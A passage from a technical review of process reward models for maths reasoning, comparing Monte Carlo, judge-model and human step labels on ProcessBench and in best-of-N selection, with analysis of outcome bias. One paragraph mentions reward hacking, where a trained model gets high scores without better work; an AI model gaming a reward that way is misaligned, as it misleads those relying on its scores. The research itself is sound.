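Errors placed too late followed a different pattern, which depended on the completer. With the stronger Qwen model, they were concentrated on problems it usually solved, while with the Llama model they were spread more evenly. Ding and colleagues explain that a strong completer repairs the first mistake, so its rollouts start to fail only after later mistakes accumulate. On problems with a success rate of 75% or more, the labels were usually close to the true position but tended to be late. In the invented counts for the earlier cosine problem, the error was also one step late.

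A completer can therefore be too weak or too strong for a problem. Ding and colleagues point out that a very capable model may reach the right answer to a very simple problem from any prefix, however bad, in which case its rollouts carry no information about the steps. Even so, the labels were cleaner overall on problems that the completer usually solved, so on this benchmark a completer being too weak seems to have harmed the labels more than its being too strong.

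Overall, Ding and colleagues counted 56.2% of the solutions as mislabelled with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary training sets, since most ProcessBench problems are at competition or Olympiad level and half of its sampled solutions have wrong answers. The small difference between the completers is more informative, because if a better completer makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other, its total may fall only slightly.

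### Agreement with human step labels

Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels more directly. They used seven completers to produce hard labels for steps in the PRM800K test set and checked these against the human labels. The F1 in the table is the standard classification F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not the ProcessBench score.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong steps caught, as a share of all steps | Correct steps passed, as a share of all steps |
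|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 37% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 22% | 41% |

The last two columns are not in the original. They are calculated from the accuracy *A* and the F1 score *F*, using the fact that correctly labelled steps in the class that F1 tracks make up *F*(1 − *A*)/(2(1 − *F*)) of all steps. This assumes that F1 tracks wrong steps. The scores that Xie and colleagues report after their own correction support the assumption. The correction can only turn positive labels negative, and it increases the share of steps correctly placed in the class that F1 tracks.

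An accuracy of 61% to 67% may not be much better than giving every step the same label, which could be right up to about 60% of the time. At least 40% of the test's steps are wrong, because one completer's labels correctly flagged that many, and at least 41% are correct, because another's correctly passed that many. Neither kind of step can therefore make up more than about 60% of the test.

Increasing the completer's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters in the general-purpose series raised accuracy by only two points, and the 32-billion model did worse on both measures than the smallest mathematics model. Xie and colleagues also found poor agreement with the human labels whatever the number of rollouts. The difference between the two model families was larger than the effect of size. Labeling with the general-purpose models marked more of the correct steps as correct but far fewer of the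 wrong steps as wrong, as we would expect if those models repair mistakes more readily, though the comparison doesn't test that explanation directly.

These results seem to conflict with *Math-Shepherd*, where the labels did much better. Wang and colleagues found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer, using four rollouts, matched their own judgement on 86% of 160 steps, and that larger completers gave better labels. But those steps came from grade-school problems, and the completers were models from 2023. If a completer's main weakness is failing after correct steps, a stronger one will improve the labels. The steps in PRM800K come from competition problems, and its creators deliberately favoured wrong solutions that a PRM had scored highly, so it contains many mistakes that are easy to miss and a strong completer might still repair.

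*Math-Shepherd* reports another result that suggests the same trade-off. The labels got much worse when Wang and colleagues removed the test questions from the completer's training data, and they concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. This would reduce false negatives, but a completer that has learned the answer to a question may also produce it after a false step, which could add false positives on solutions that contain more errors.

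### Right answers with wrong steps

Monte Carlo labelling checks only a rollout's final answer, so it depends on right answers coming from sound reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they measured how often right answers do come from sound reasoning.

| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with at least one wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
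| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Every model that wrote solutions for the benchmark had a higher rate on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend when they checked right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand.

The experts counted a step as wrong if it was false, but also if it left out a condition or justification that the solution needed. This may partly explain the steep rise, since one can often find the answer to an Olympiad problem by trying small cases without proving that there are no others.

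The problem about *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = (*abc*)² illustrates both faults. The one solution with the right answer finds 1, 2 and 3 by trial and error, and shows along the way that *c* = 3 solves *c*³ − 4*c*² + 9 = 0. Later the same equation reappears, with the false claim that it has no positive integer roots. This contradicts the earlier work, but the right triple has already been found, so the final answer is still correct.

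A solution that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step will usually get positive labels throughout. Its last step gets a 1 because the answer is right. For each earlier step, the solution itself shows that a model can reach the right answer from there, so a completer of similar ability has a good chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. The solution then enters the training data as an example of fully correct reasoning. Some methods skip the rollouts for solutions with right answers. Ding and colleagues accept these solutions as correct without checking their steps, but only on problems that the model usually solves, where they found fewer hidden errors. They describe the remaining errors as a kind of noise that Monte Carlo estimation can't deal with.

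On harder problems, Monte Carlo labeling marks more wrong steps as correct and more correct steps as wrong. A method that treated every solution with a right answer as free of errors would overlook 7 of the 207 flawed solutions (about 3%) in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, and 259 of 759 (34%) in the Omni-MATH part. The other flawed solutions have wrong answers, but their labels also depend on rollouts, which are themselves solutions by a language model. If about half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems contain a wrong step, a successful rollout is weak evidence that the reasoning before it was sound. Correct steps in the same problems often get no successful rollouts, so they are labeled as wrong.

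Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend heavily on the model that produces the solutions, so a PRM trained on them may not generalize to another model's steps.

Labels are also wrong when the reference answer is wrong, because every correct rollout then counts as a failure. No completer can fix this. Zheng and colleagues discarded a small number of solutions (fewer than 1%) whose answers didn't match the reference even though the experts found no error in them. Most were for Olympiad-level problems. Ding and colleagues suspect that wrong reference answers, along with unsolvable problems, are why adding synthetic mathematics problems to their training data made their PRM considerably worse.

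### Positive labels with few successful rollouts

A hard label of 1 doesn't show how many rollouts succeeded. For problems with images, Li and colleagues model how much to trust such a label given the number of successes. They start with a beta distribution over the completer's unknown success rate at a step, with parameters *α* and *β*. If *s* of *N* rollouts succeed, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, with parameters *α* + *s* and *β* + *N* − *s*. They call a step reliable if its true success rate is at least a threshold *τ*. The chance that a step labeled 1 is unreliable is then the probability that the updated distribution assigns to rates below *τ*, which falls with each additional success.

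Suppose a step is unreliable if its true success rate is below 0.25, and all success rates are equally likely before any rollouts. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, the chance that the step is unreliable is 95%. With four successes it is 43%, and with eight it is about 1%.

Li and colleagues also use a simplified model to analyze how unreliable labels affect training. If labels flip at random with probability *η*, the part of the average squared gradient that reflects genuine uncertainty about the step is multiplied by 1 − 4*η*, and the flips add a second part proportional to *η*. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, only the second part remains.

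The model is useful, but it defines reliability by value. With a threshold of 0.25, a correct step counts as unreliable if the completer solves the problem one time in ten, even though the step's positive label is correct. Li and colleagues link low value to wrong labels by arguing separately that a few successes out of 16 are often accidents.

Li and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that the steps with few successes include correct steps in hard problems as well as disguised errors. If most positive steps with one or two successes were wrong, relabelling them as negative should improve the PRM. Li and colleagues tried this with PRMs built on two different models and tested them on VisualProcessBench, a set of human-labelled steps from problems with images. With InternVL2.5-8B, F1 was 65.1 when one success was enough for a positive label, 64.3 when the rule required two, and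 63.0 when it required three. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores were 65.6, 65.3 and 62.7. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same decline with stricter thresholds on text-only problems.

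## Experiments that change only the source of the labels

Wrong labels don't always produce a bad model, because a PRM trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions could average out many labelling mistakes if they were random. Researchers can test this by training the same model on labels from different sources. Zheng and colleagues found an early hint that the source matters when they built ProcessBench. A PRM they trained on PRM800K's human labels had an average F1 of 56.5, while the best of five open PRMs reached 42.1. They suspected that automatic labels caused the gap, but the PRMs also differed in their base models and training solutions.

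### Four sets of labels for one base model

Zhang and colleagues removed one of these differences by fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four training sets. The first was the public Math-Shepherd data. The second was 860,000 new solutions with Monte Carlo labels. Newer Qwen mathematics models wrote both the solutions and the rollouts. The third had the same 860,000 solutions, but with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model. It analysed each solution paragraph by paragraph, without a reference answer, and stopped at the first error. The fourth was PRM800K, without the problems that also appear in the test.

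| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new set | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judging model, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

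Only the two sets of 860,000 give a controlled comparison, because they share the same problems, solutions and base model. The judging model's labels raised the average F1 by 6.4 points, but the effect depended heavily on problem difficulty. Monte Carlo labels did 13 points better on grade-school problems, the two were about even on MATH, and the judging model's labels did 20 and 16 points better on the two Olympiad sets.

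Even this pair differs in more than what the labels measure. The judging model has 72 billion parameters and scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly, so some of the 6.4 points could come from the PRM learning part of a larger model's skill. Ding and colleagues describe training on such labels as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one.

The other comparisons change more than one thing at once. For the larger Monte Carlo set, newer and stronger models also wrote and completed the solutions. Zhang and colleagues take the 11-point difference between the two sets as a sign that more data helps. But in their own earlier trial, at least three million solutions gave almost the same F1 as the 860,000 did here, which suggests that size had little effect on the difference.

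The PRM trained on human labels scored ten points higher than the next best, with the fewest examples. Its labels cover only MATH problems, yet it also did best on both Olympiad sets. Part of this lead may come from how the solutions were chosen. PRM800K's solutions were selected to favour convincing wrong ones, and only 14.2% end in a right answer. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Monte Carlo or judge labels might also have done better on the same solutions.

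### Missed errors and false alarms

The Monte Carlo models failed in different ways, as shown by the two accuracies that each F1 score combines. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first error, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it passed.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
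| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| Monte Carlo, new set | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Judging model, same solutions | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Human, PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels is lenient. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in about 30 of the 759 solutions that contained errors, and passed 95% of the correct solutions.

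On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels rejected about 199 of the 339 correct solutions, whereas the one trained on the judging model's labels rejected about 10. The Monte Carlo PRM also found only 12.7% of the first errors in flawed solutions. Flawed solutions average 8.9 steps, so a checker that flagged one random step in 59% of solutions, the rate at which this PRM rejected correct ones, would find roughly 7%.

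The model's low score on flawed solutions probably comes more from flagging the wrong step than from flagging none. If it flags flawed solutions at least as often as correct ones, it flags at least 59% of them. It flags the right step in only 12.7%, so it flags the wrong step in at least 46%. A lower cut-off might therefore improve accuracy on both correct and flawed solutions to these problems by removing some of the early flags, though the model would probably miss more errors on easy problems.

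A model that predicts value could pass incorrect steps that the completer can often repair and reject correct steps in problems that the completer almost never solves. On easy problems, the value starts high and usually falls sharply after an error, so value and step correctness mostly agree. On hard problems, the value is low from the start.

This account predicts that false alarms increase with difficulty under Monte Carlo labels but not under the judging model's labels. The accuracies mostly fit this prediction. With the new Monte Carlo labels, the share of correct solutions passed fell from 91.2% on GSM8K to 71.9% on MATH and to about half on the Olympiad sets. With the judging model's labels on the same solutions, it never fell below 94.8%. The difference of 56 points on OlympiadBench is too large to be explained by chance, so the labels are the likely cause.

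Other details fit less well. Every correct solution in ProcessBench shows that some model could solve the problem, so an ideal value model should reject fewer correct solutions than this PRM did. But the PRM receives only the text, and may have learned that attempts at hard-looking problems usually fail. The Math-Shepherd result is harder to explain. Its completer was weaker, which should have produced more false alarms on Olympiad problems, but the Math-Shepherd PRM raised very few. Its training problems came only from GSM8K and MATH, so the training data didn't show how often the completer failed on harder problems.

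The base model also affects the balance. The original Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which was trained from a different base model on the same kind of labels, passed 71.1% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions instead of 93.8%. The accuracies alone therefore can't confirm that these mistakes come from value prediction. A direct test would compare each PRM's scores with the completer's success rate from the same prefixes.

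### Choosing among eight answers

The same PRMs ranked in a different order when Zhang and colleagues used them for best-of-8 selection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and each PRM selected the solution with the highest product of step scores.

| Method of choosing | Average share of right answers |
|---|---|
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd | 64.3% |
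| PRM, Monte Carlo labels, new set | 65.9% |
| PRM, judging model's labels | 65.3% |
| PRM, human labels | 64.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
| Perfect choice | 74.7% |

The Math-Shepherd model came last on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench, and the order of the other models on best-of-8 was the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 checks only final answers, so accepting a wrong step doesn't lower a PRM's score if the solution's final answer is right. A model that predicts whether the final answer is right would have an advantage on best-of-8.

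The explanation is reasonable, but the differences are very small. The PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels scored 1.0 point higher on average than the one trained on human labels, and most of that lead comes from a single test set, Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9% against 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems out of 272. Across the other six sets, the average lead is about 0.4 points. In the group's earlier trial, PRMs trained on hard and soft labels from the same rollouts differed by 1.1 points in best-of-8, although they had the same average F1 on ProcessBench.

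The PRMs' ranking also depends on how one combines the step scores. Taking the minimum instead of the product raised the human-label PRM from 64.9% to 65.6%. The Math-Shepherd PRM trailed the human-label PRM by 0.6 points with the product but led by 0.7 with the last step's score. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote in the main comparison. The reversal is much weaker evidence about the labels than the large differences on ProcessBench.

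### Step labels and outcome labels on identical solutions

Lightman and colleagues had already run a more tightly controlled experiment in 2023, though it compared step labels with outcome labels and used no Monte Carlo labels. They needed it because they had trained their main PRM and ORM on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and had no overlap with PRM800K, so they could not attribute the PRM's better results to the labels alone.

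Human labels for a fair comparison would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM in place of annotators. It labelled solutions for much smaller models, whose pretraining had used roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4's. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained verifiers on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first step that it marked as wrong. A step counted as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative, a low cut-off chosen because the PRM tended to be too favourable.
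- **Outcome labels from the large PRM**, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.
- **Outcome labels from the final answer**, as for an ordinary ORM.

This design separates two weaknesses of ordinary outcome labels. They count solutions with right answers and wrong steps as correct, and they don't show where the first error is. Replacing final-answer labels with the large PRM's outcome labels addresses the first weakness, and adding its step labels addresses the second. For a fully correct solution, the large PRM's step labels add no information beyond its outcome label.

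The researchers tested each verifier by using it to choose among up to 500 solutions. Step labels beat both kinds of outcome label at every training-set size, and the large PRM's outcome labels did noticeably better than final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit of step labels to easier credit assignment, since the model no longer has to infer which step ruined a solution. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and a label of "incorrect" carries little information.

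Better step labels therefore improved the choice of final answers in the 2023 experiment, but seemed to make it slightly worse in best-of-8. The number of candidates may be part of the reason, since a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that a verifier could score too highly. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the large ORM became slightly less accurate as the pool grew, while the large PRM did not. But Zhang and colleagues saw little sign of this effect at 64 candidates, where human labels gave 55.2% across six test sets and Math-Shepherd labels gave 54.9%. The two experiments also used different models and different outcome-based labels, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither the 2023 experiment nor the best-of-8 test measured how well a verifier finds the first error.

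### Similar comparisons by other groups

Few groups have repeated the controlled comparison. The closest replication is in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 128,000 solutions with hard labels from eight rollouts. Its average F1 was 30.4. They then had a judging model read the successful rollouts and discount those that had explicitly corrected the step in question. With the solutions and rollouts unchanged, the new labels raised F1 to 44.3. (The accuracies that they report imply slightly higher scores, about 31 and 47.)

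This gain is hard to attribute to a more capable judging model, because the one used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored only 32.6 on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find first errors. Checking whether a rollout went back and corrected a step is probably easier than judging the step from scratch.

The corrected labels also reduced missed errors much more than false alarms. On MATH, the share of first errors found rose from 21.5% to 41.9%, while the share of correct solutions passed rose only from 77.8% to 78.5%. On OlympiadBench, the first figure rose from 12.6% to 22.5% and the second from 60.1% to 61.2%. The correction only turns positive labels negative, so it can't fix the labels of correct steps that the completer failed to finish. The results are what we would expect if wrong positive labels caused the missed errors and wrong negative labels caused the false alarms.

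The best-of-8 reversal did not reappear. In the same experiment, the corrected labels raised the average share of right answers from 71.5% to 74.7% when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. Ding and colleagues also reran best-of-8 for several PRMs on a shared set of solutions. The PRM trained on human labels chose correctly 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels and 68.7% for majority vote. These tests used other scoring rules and did not include the 860,000-solution Monte Carlo set, but they give no reason to think that Monte Carlo labels are generally better for choosing answers.

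Training on human labels does not always give a higher F1 on ProcessBench. *SCAN* reports an F1 of 59.1 for a PRM trained only on Monte Carlo labels, after adjustments for noise, and 56.5 for one trained on human labels. However, the Monte Carlo PRM still raised many false alarms on OlympiadBench, where it passed 47.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels.

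*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a PRM directly on a judging model's probabilities. Compared with a supervised PRM trained on the same dataset, this PRM was more robust to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing better work. This result is about using the PRM as a reward and doesn't measure how accurately it finds the first error in a solution.

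*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trained versions of one model on step labels alone and on outcome labels alone. Step labels gave a slightly higher ProcessBench score (58.3 to 56.2), but outcome labels did slightly better in best-of-N (74.2% to 72.0%). The step labels came from a fifth of PRM800K and the outcome labels from a different collection of solutions, so the training solutions changed along with the labels.

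## Signs that trained models score the answer and not the step

A PRM can score low on ProcessBench because it judges the final answer instead of the steps, or because it is bad at judging steps, so a low score alone doesn't show outcome bias. One difference is that only a PRM that judges answers should score a wrong step differently depending on whether the final answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of outcome bias in several open PRMs, and their figures also allow a comparison that they did not report.

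### Wrong steps behind right answers

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the first error in these solutions, averaged over the four problem sets. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located it in 13.9% of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct located it in 3.8% after training on the same Math-Shepherd data, and in 38.2% after training on the human labels in PRM800K.

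These averages weight each problem set equally, although only seven of the 521 solutions are for GSM8K problems, so one GSM8K solution moves a PRM's average by 3.6 points. Skywork-PRM-7B, another open PRM, averages 27.8% because it located the error in four of those seven, but it located only about 16.5% of the errors across all 521 solutions. The other three PRMs are less affected, with rates of 14.0%, 3.6% and 33.4% when every solution counts equally.

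A low rate could still mean that a PRM misses errors whether the final answer is right or wrong. To check this, we can compare it with the rate for flawed solutions that end in a wrong answer, which we calculate by subtracting the right-answer cases from the published totals. The table shows both rates for the three harder problem sets. It includes EurusPRM-Stage2 as a PRM that should show outcome bias, because its step scores come from a model trained only on labels for whole solutions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of first errors located when the final answer is right, and the second is the percentage when it is wrong.

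| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 12.8 / 19.0 | 13.7 / 15.4 | 14.7 / 14.0 |
| Qwen model, Math-Shepherd labels | 9.6 / 20.6 | 4.3 / 8.4 | 1.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen model, human labels | 50.0 / 47.6 | 31.7 / 37.0 | 28.2 / 30.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.7 / 38.0 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 20.8 / 24.2 |

The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels was about half as likely to locate an error when the solution's final answer was right than when it was wrong, and less than a quarter as likely on Omni-MATH. The same base model trained on human labels did about equally well on both kinds of solution. This difference between the two models is the clearest sign of outcome bias in the published figures, although their training sets also contain different solutions.

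Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is a weaker example of outcome bias than its 13.9% suggests. Its results hardly depend on the final answer, except perhaps on MATH, where the six-point difference could be due to chance. Its main problem is that it locates few errors of any kind.

The PRM trained on human labels does only slightly worse on errors in right-answer solutions than on errors in wrong-answer ones. It does five points worse on OlympiadBench, two points worse on Omni-MATH and no worse on MATH. This is evidence against the explanation that PRMs miss errors in right-answer solutions mainly because those errors, such as missing justifications, are harder to see. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRMs also struggle with deliberately damaged solutions that keep a valid answer.

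Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, print the step scores for one such solution. The problem is to compute the product

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8)

The first seven steps correctly reduce the expression to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8). Step 8 introduces the formula for a sum of sines, although the expression is a product. The next few steps evaluate the sum as √2, when its true value is about 1.31. Step 14 notes that none of this helps, and step 15 gives the correct answer, 1/8, without deriving it.

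Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B gave steps 8 to 13 between 72 and 79 out of 100, close to the 77 to 88 it had given the correct steps before them. These scores resemble reasonable estimates of the chance of reaching the right answer, since a solver can abandon the detour and still get there. But the model gave step 15, which contains the right answer, only 36, its lowest score in the solution. An accurate outcome verifier would have scored that step highly.

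### The position of the lowest score

Another sign is that some PRMs often give their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest one largely decides whether the solution wins at best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues scored solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote for best-of-8. The lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for four PRMs: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRM models. The share was much lower for the PRMs the group trained on filtered labels. The researchers conclude that some PRMs select solutions mainly by scoring the final answer.

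Finding the lowest score on the last step 40% of the time is well above chance. Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, so a lowest score at a random position would fall on the last step about 11% to 20% of the time.

A verifier that judges steps rather than outcomes could still produce this pattern, because a mistake often becomes visible in the final step. In the earlier cosine problem, for example, anyone can check *n* = 28 against the original equation, while the false identity two lines above is easier to overlook. Such a verifier could also become more confident that something is wrong as the consequences of an error accumulate.

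However, the first error rarely occurs in the final step. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors in ProcessBench come early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 for the Olympiad sets. A good step verifier should therefore have given a low score before the final step. On the same solutions, the filtered PRMs gave the final step their lowest score much less often, so the solutions can't explain the whole pattern.

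The pattern doesn't quite fit an ideal value model either. Such a model would give the last step a value of 1 whenever the solution ends in the right answer, so it would put its lowest score there only in solutions with wrong answers. Majority vote was right on 66.2% of the problems in this experiment, and single solutions are usually a little less accurate, so perhaps two in five were wrong. Nearly all of these would need to have their lowest score on the final step to produce a share above 40%. More likely, the four PRMs also gave the final step their lowest score in some solutions with right answers, much as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B gave its lowest score to the step that stated 1/8.

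Some of this may be due to a step's position. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public PRMs on 4,687 solutions, using changes that should not affect whether the steps are correct. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM, both among the four above, were most sensitive to a step's position. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was most sensitive to changes that increase the number of steps.

The count also ignores how low the lowest score is. A PRM might give every step of a fully correct solution about 0.99, in which case the position of the minimum would mean very little. A more informative test would measure how far the score falls at the last step, separately for right and wrong answers.

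The EurusPRM models make it harder to attribute final-step minima to Monte Carlo labels. They were trained on labels for whole solutions, so their final-step minima are unsurprising but can't have come from rollouts. At most, the test shows an effect of learning from final answers in general. Of the four PRMs, Zhang and colleagues describe only Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B as trained on rollouts.

### Which step score picks the best solution

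Zhang and colleagues report that, for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, best-of-8 selection worked better using the last step's score than using the product or minimum of the step scores. This is expected if the scores are values, meaning estimates of the chance of reaching a correct answer. For PRMs trained on human labels or a judging model's labels, the product and minimum worked better.

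Their full results are less consistent. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across seven test sets under the three rules, in the order last, product, minimum. The two columns are for solutions written by the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct.

| PRM | Source of labels | 7B writer | 72B writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model | Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
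| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo, similar method | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions | 58.9 / 62.0 / 63.0 | 68.0 / 67.7 / 69.6 |
| Qwen model | Human, PRM800K | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |

The first row fits the prediction only when the smaller model writes the solutions. When the larger model writes them, the three rules give almost the same result. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on the same labels, but the last score has no advantage there, whichever model writes the solutions. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, whose developers followed Math-Shepherd's training method, does best with the product. EurusPRM-Stage2 should be the most outcome-like model in the table, but its last score is the worst of the three rules by at least three points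 when the smaller model writes the solutions.

MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice test set, also has a large effect on these averages. The last score does worse than the product there for all five PRMs with the smaller writer. Excluding it increases the last score's lead over the product in the first row from 1.1 to 1.5 points. It also removes the product's small lead over the last score for the human-label PRM, although the minimum remains that PRM's best rule.

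The best rule for combining step scores is weak evidence about what a particular PRM has learned, because the best rule depends on who wrote the solutions and what kind of question they answer, and most of the differences between rules are roughly one point.

### An actual outcome reward model on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, on ProcessBench. An ORM normally gives one score to a complete solution, so they split each solution of *N* steps into *N* inputs and had the model score each one. The ORM's average F1 was 38.9, close to the 40.1 of the PRM they had trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. It also beat several open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B at 31.5.

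The similar averages suggest that the two models do much the same thing, but the scores by problem set do not.

| Problem set | ORM, 72B, F1 | Monte Carlo PRM, 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.5 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6 | 19.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 27.4 | 19.8 |

The PRM is 31 points ahead on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and the ORM is 18 points ahead on OlympiadBench. The ORM does poorly on GSM8K partly because it passed only 46.1% of the correct solutions. A solution that stops after two lines is probably unusual for a model that scores complete solutions, and the model may give it a low score for being unfinished. The ORM is ten times larger than the PRM, which may help it on Olympiad problems.

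The comparison shows that a model can reach this level on ProcessBench without any step labels, but not that the Monte Carlo PRM works in the same way. Showing that would require an ORM and a PRM with the same base model and training solutions, scored on the same prefixes. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result in the ORM's favour, as evidence that it has some ability to find step errors.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also plots an ORM's step scores for two solutions from Math-Shepherd's validation set. The scores jump around and match the correctness of the steps poorly. Two solutions are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate that an ORM's scores can be noisy estimates of value as well as poor measures of step correctness.

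### Tuning for best-of-N

Zhang and colleagues give a second cause of outcome bias besides the labels, arguing that most developers optimise their PRMs for best-of-N, which only checks final answers. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one that selects answers best will tend to keep one that tolerates wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. This could happen even if every training label were perfect.

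Best-of-N evaluation can favour a verifier that scores the answer over one that scores the steps, even though a PRM is meant to score the steps. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an Olympiad problem. Three have the right answer but contain a wrong step, and five have wrong answers. A perfect step verifier rejects all eight, and if it then has to choose one at random, it picks a right answer 37.5% of the time. A perfect outcome verifier picks a right answer every time.

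How often this happens depends on how common right-answer, wrong-step solutions are. In ProcessBench, they made up about half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems and nearly a fifth of those to MATH problems. However, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on the 500-problem MATH subset, and attributes this to the many possible answers, which make it hard to reach the right one by bad reasoning. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference solution, while human experts checked ProcessBench and also counted missing justifications as errors. The solutions also came from different models. If mismatches are that rare for current models, best-of-N on MATH gives developers little reason to favour tolerance of wrong steps, and any such incentive would come mainly from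 harder problems.

The tuning explanation has less evidence than the label explanation. The group compared different labels on one base model, but nobody appears to have run the matching experiment for tuning, which would keep the labels fixed, select one version of a PRM by best-of-N and another by ProcessBench, and compare them. Final-step minima can't substitute for this experiment because labels based on final answers could also produce them.

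A PRM can also be good at both choosing answers and judging steps. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions where Monte Carlo labels and a judging model agreed about the first error. It picked a right answer from eight candidates 67.6% of the time and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, both the best results of any PRM of its size. The incentive to tolerate wrong steps matters most when a developer can't improve the PRM's judgement of steps and can gain a little by making it more lenient.

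### PRMBench and answer selection

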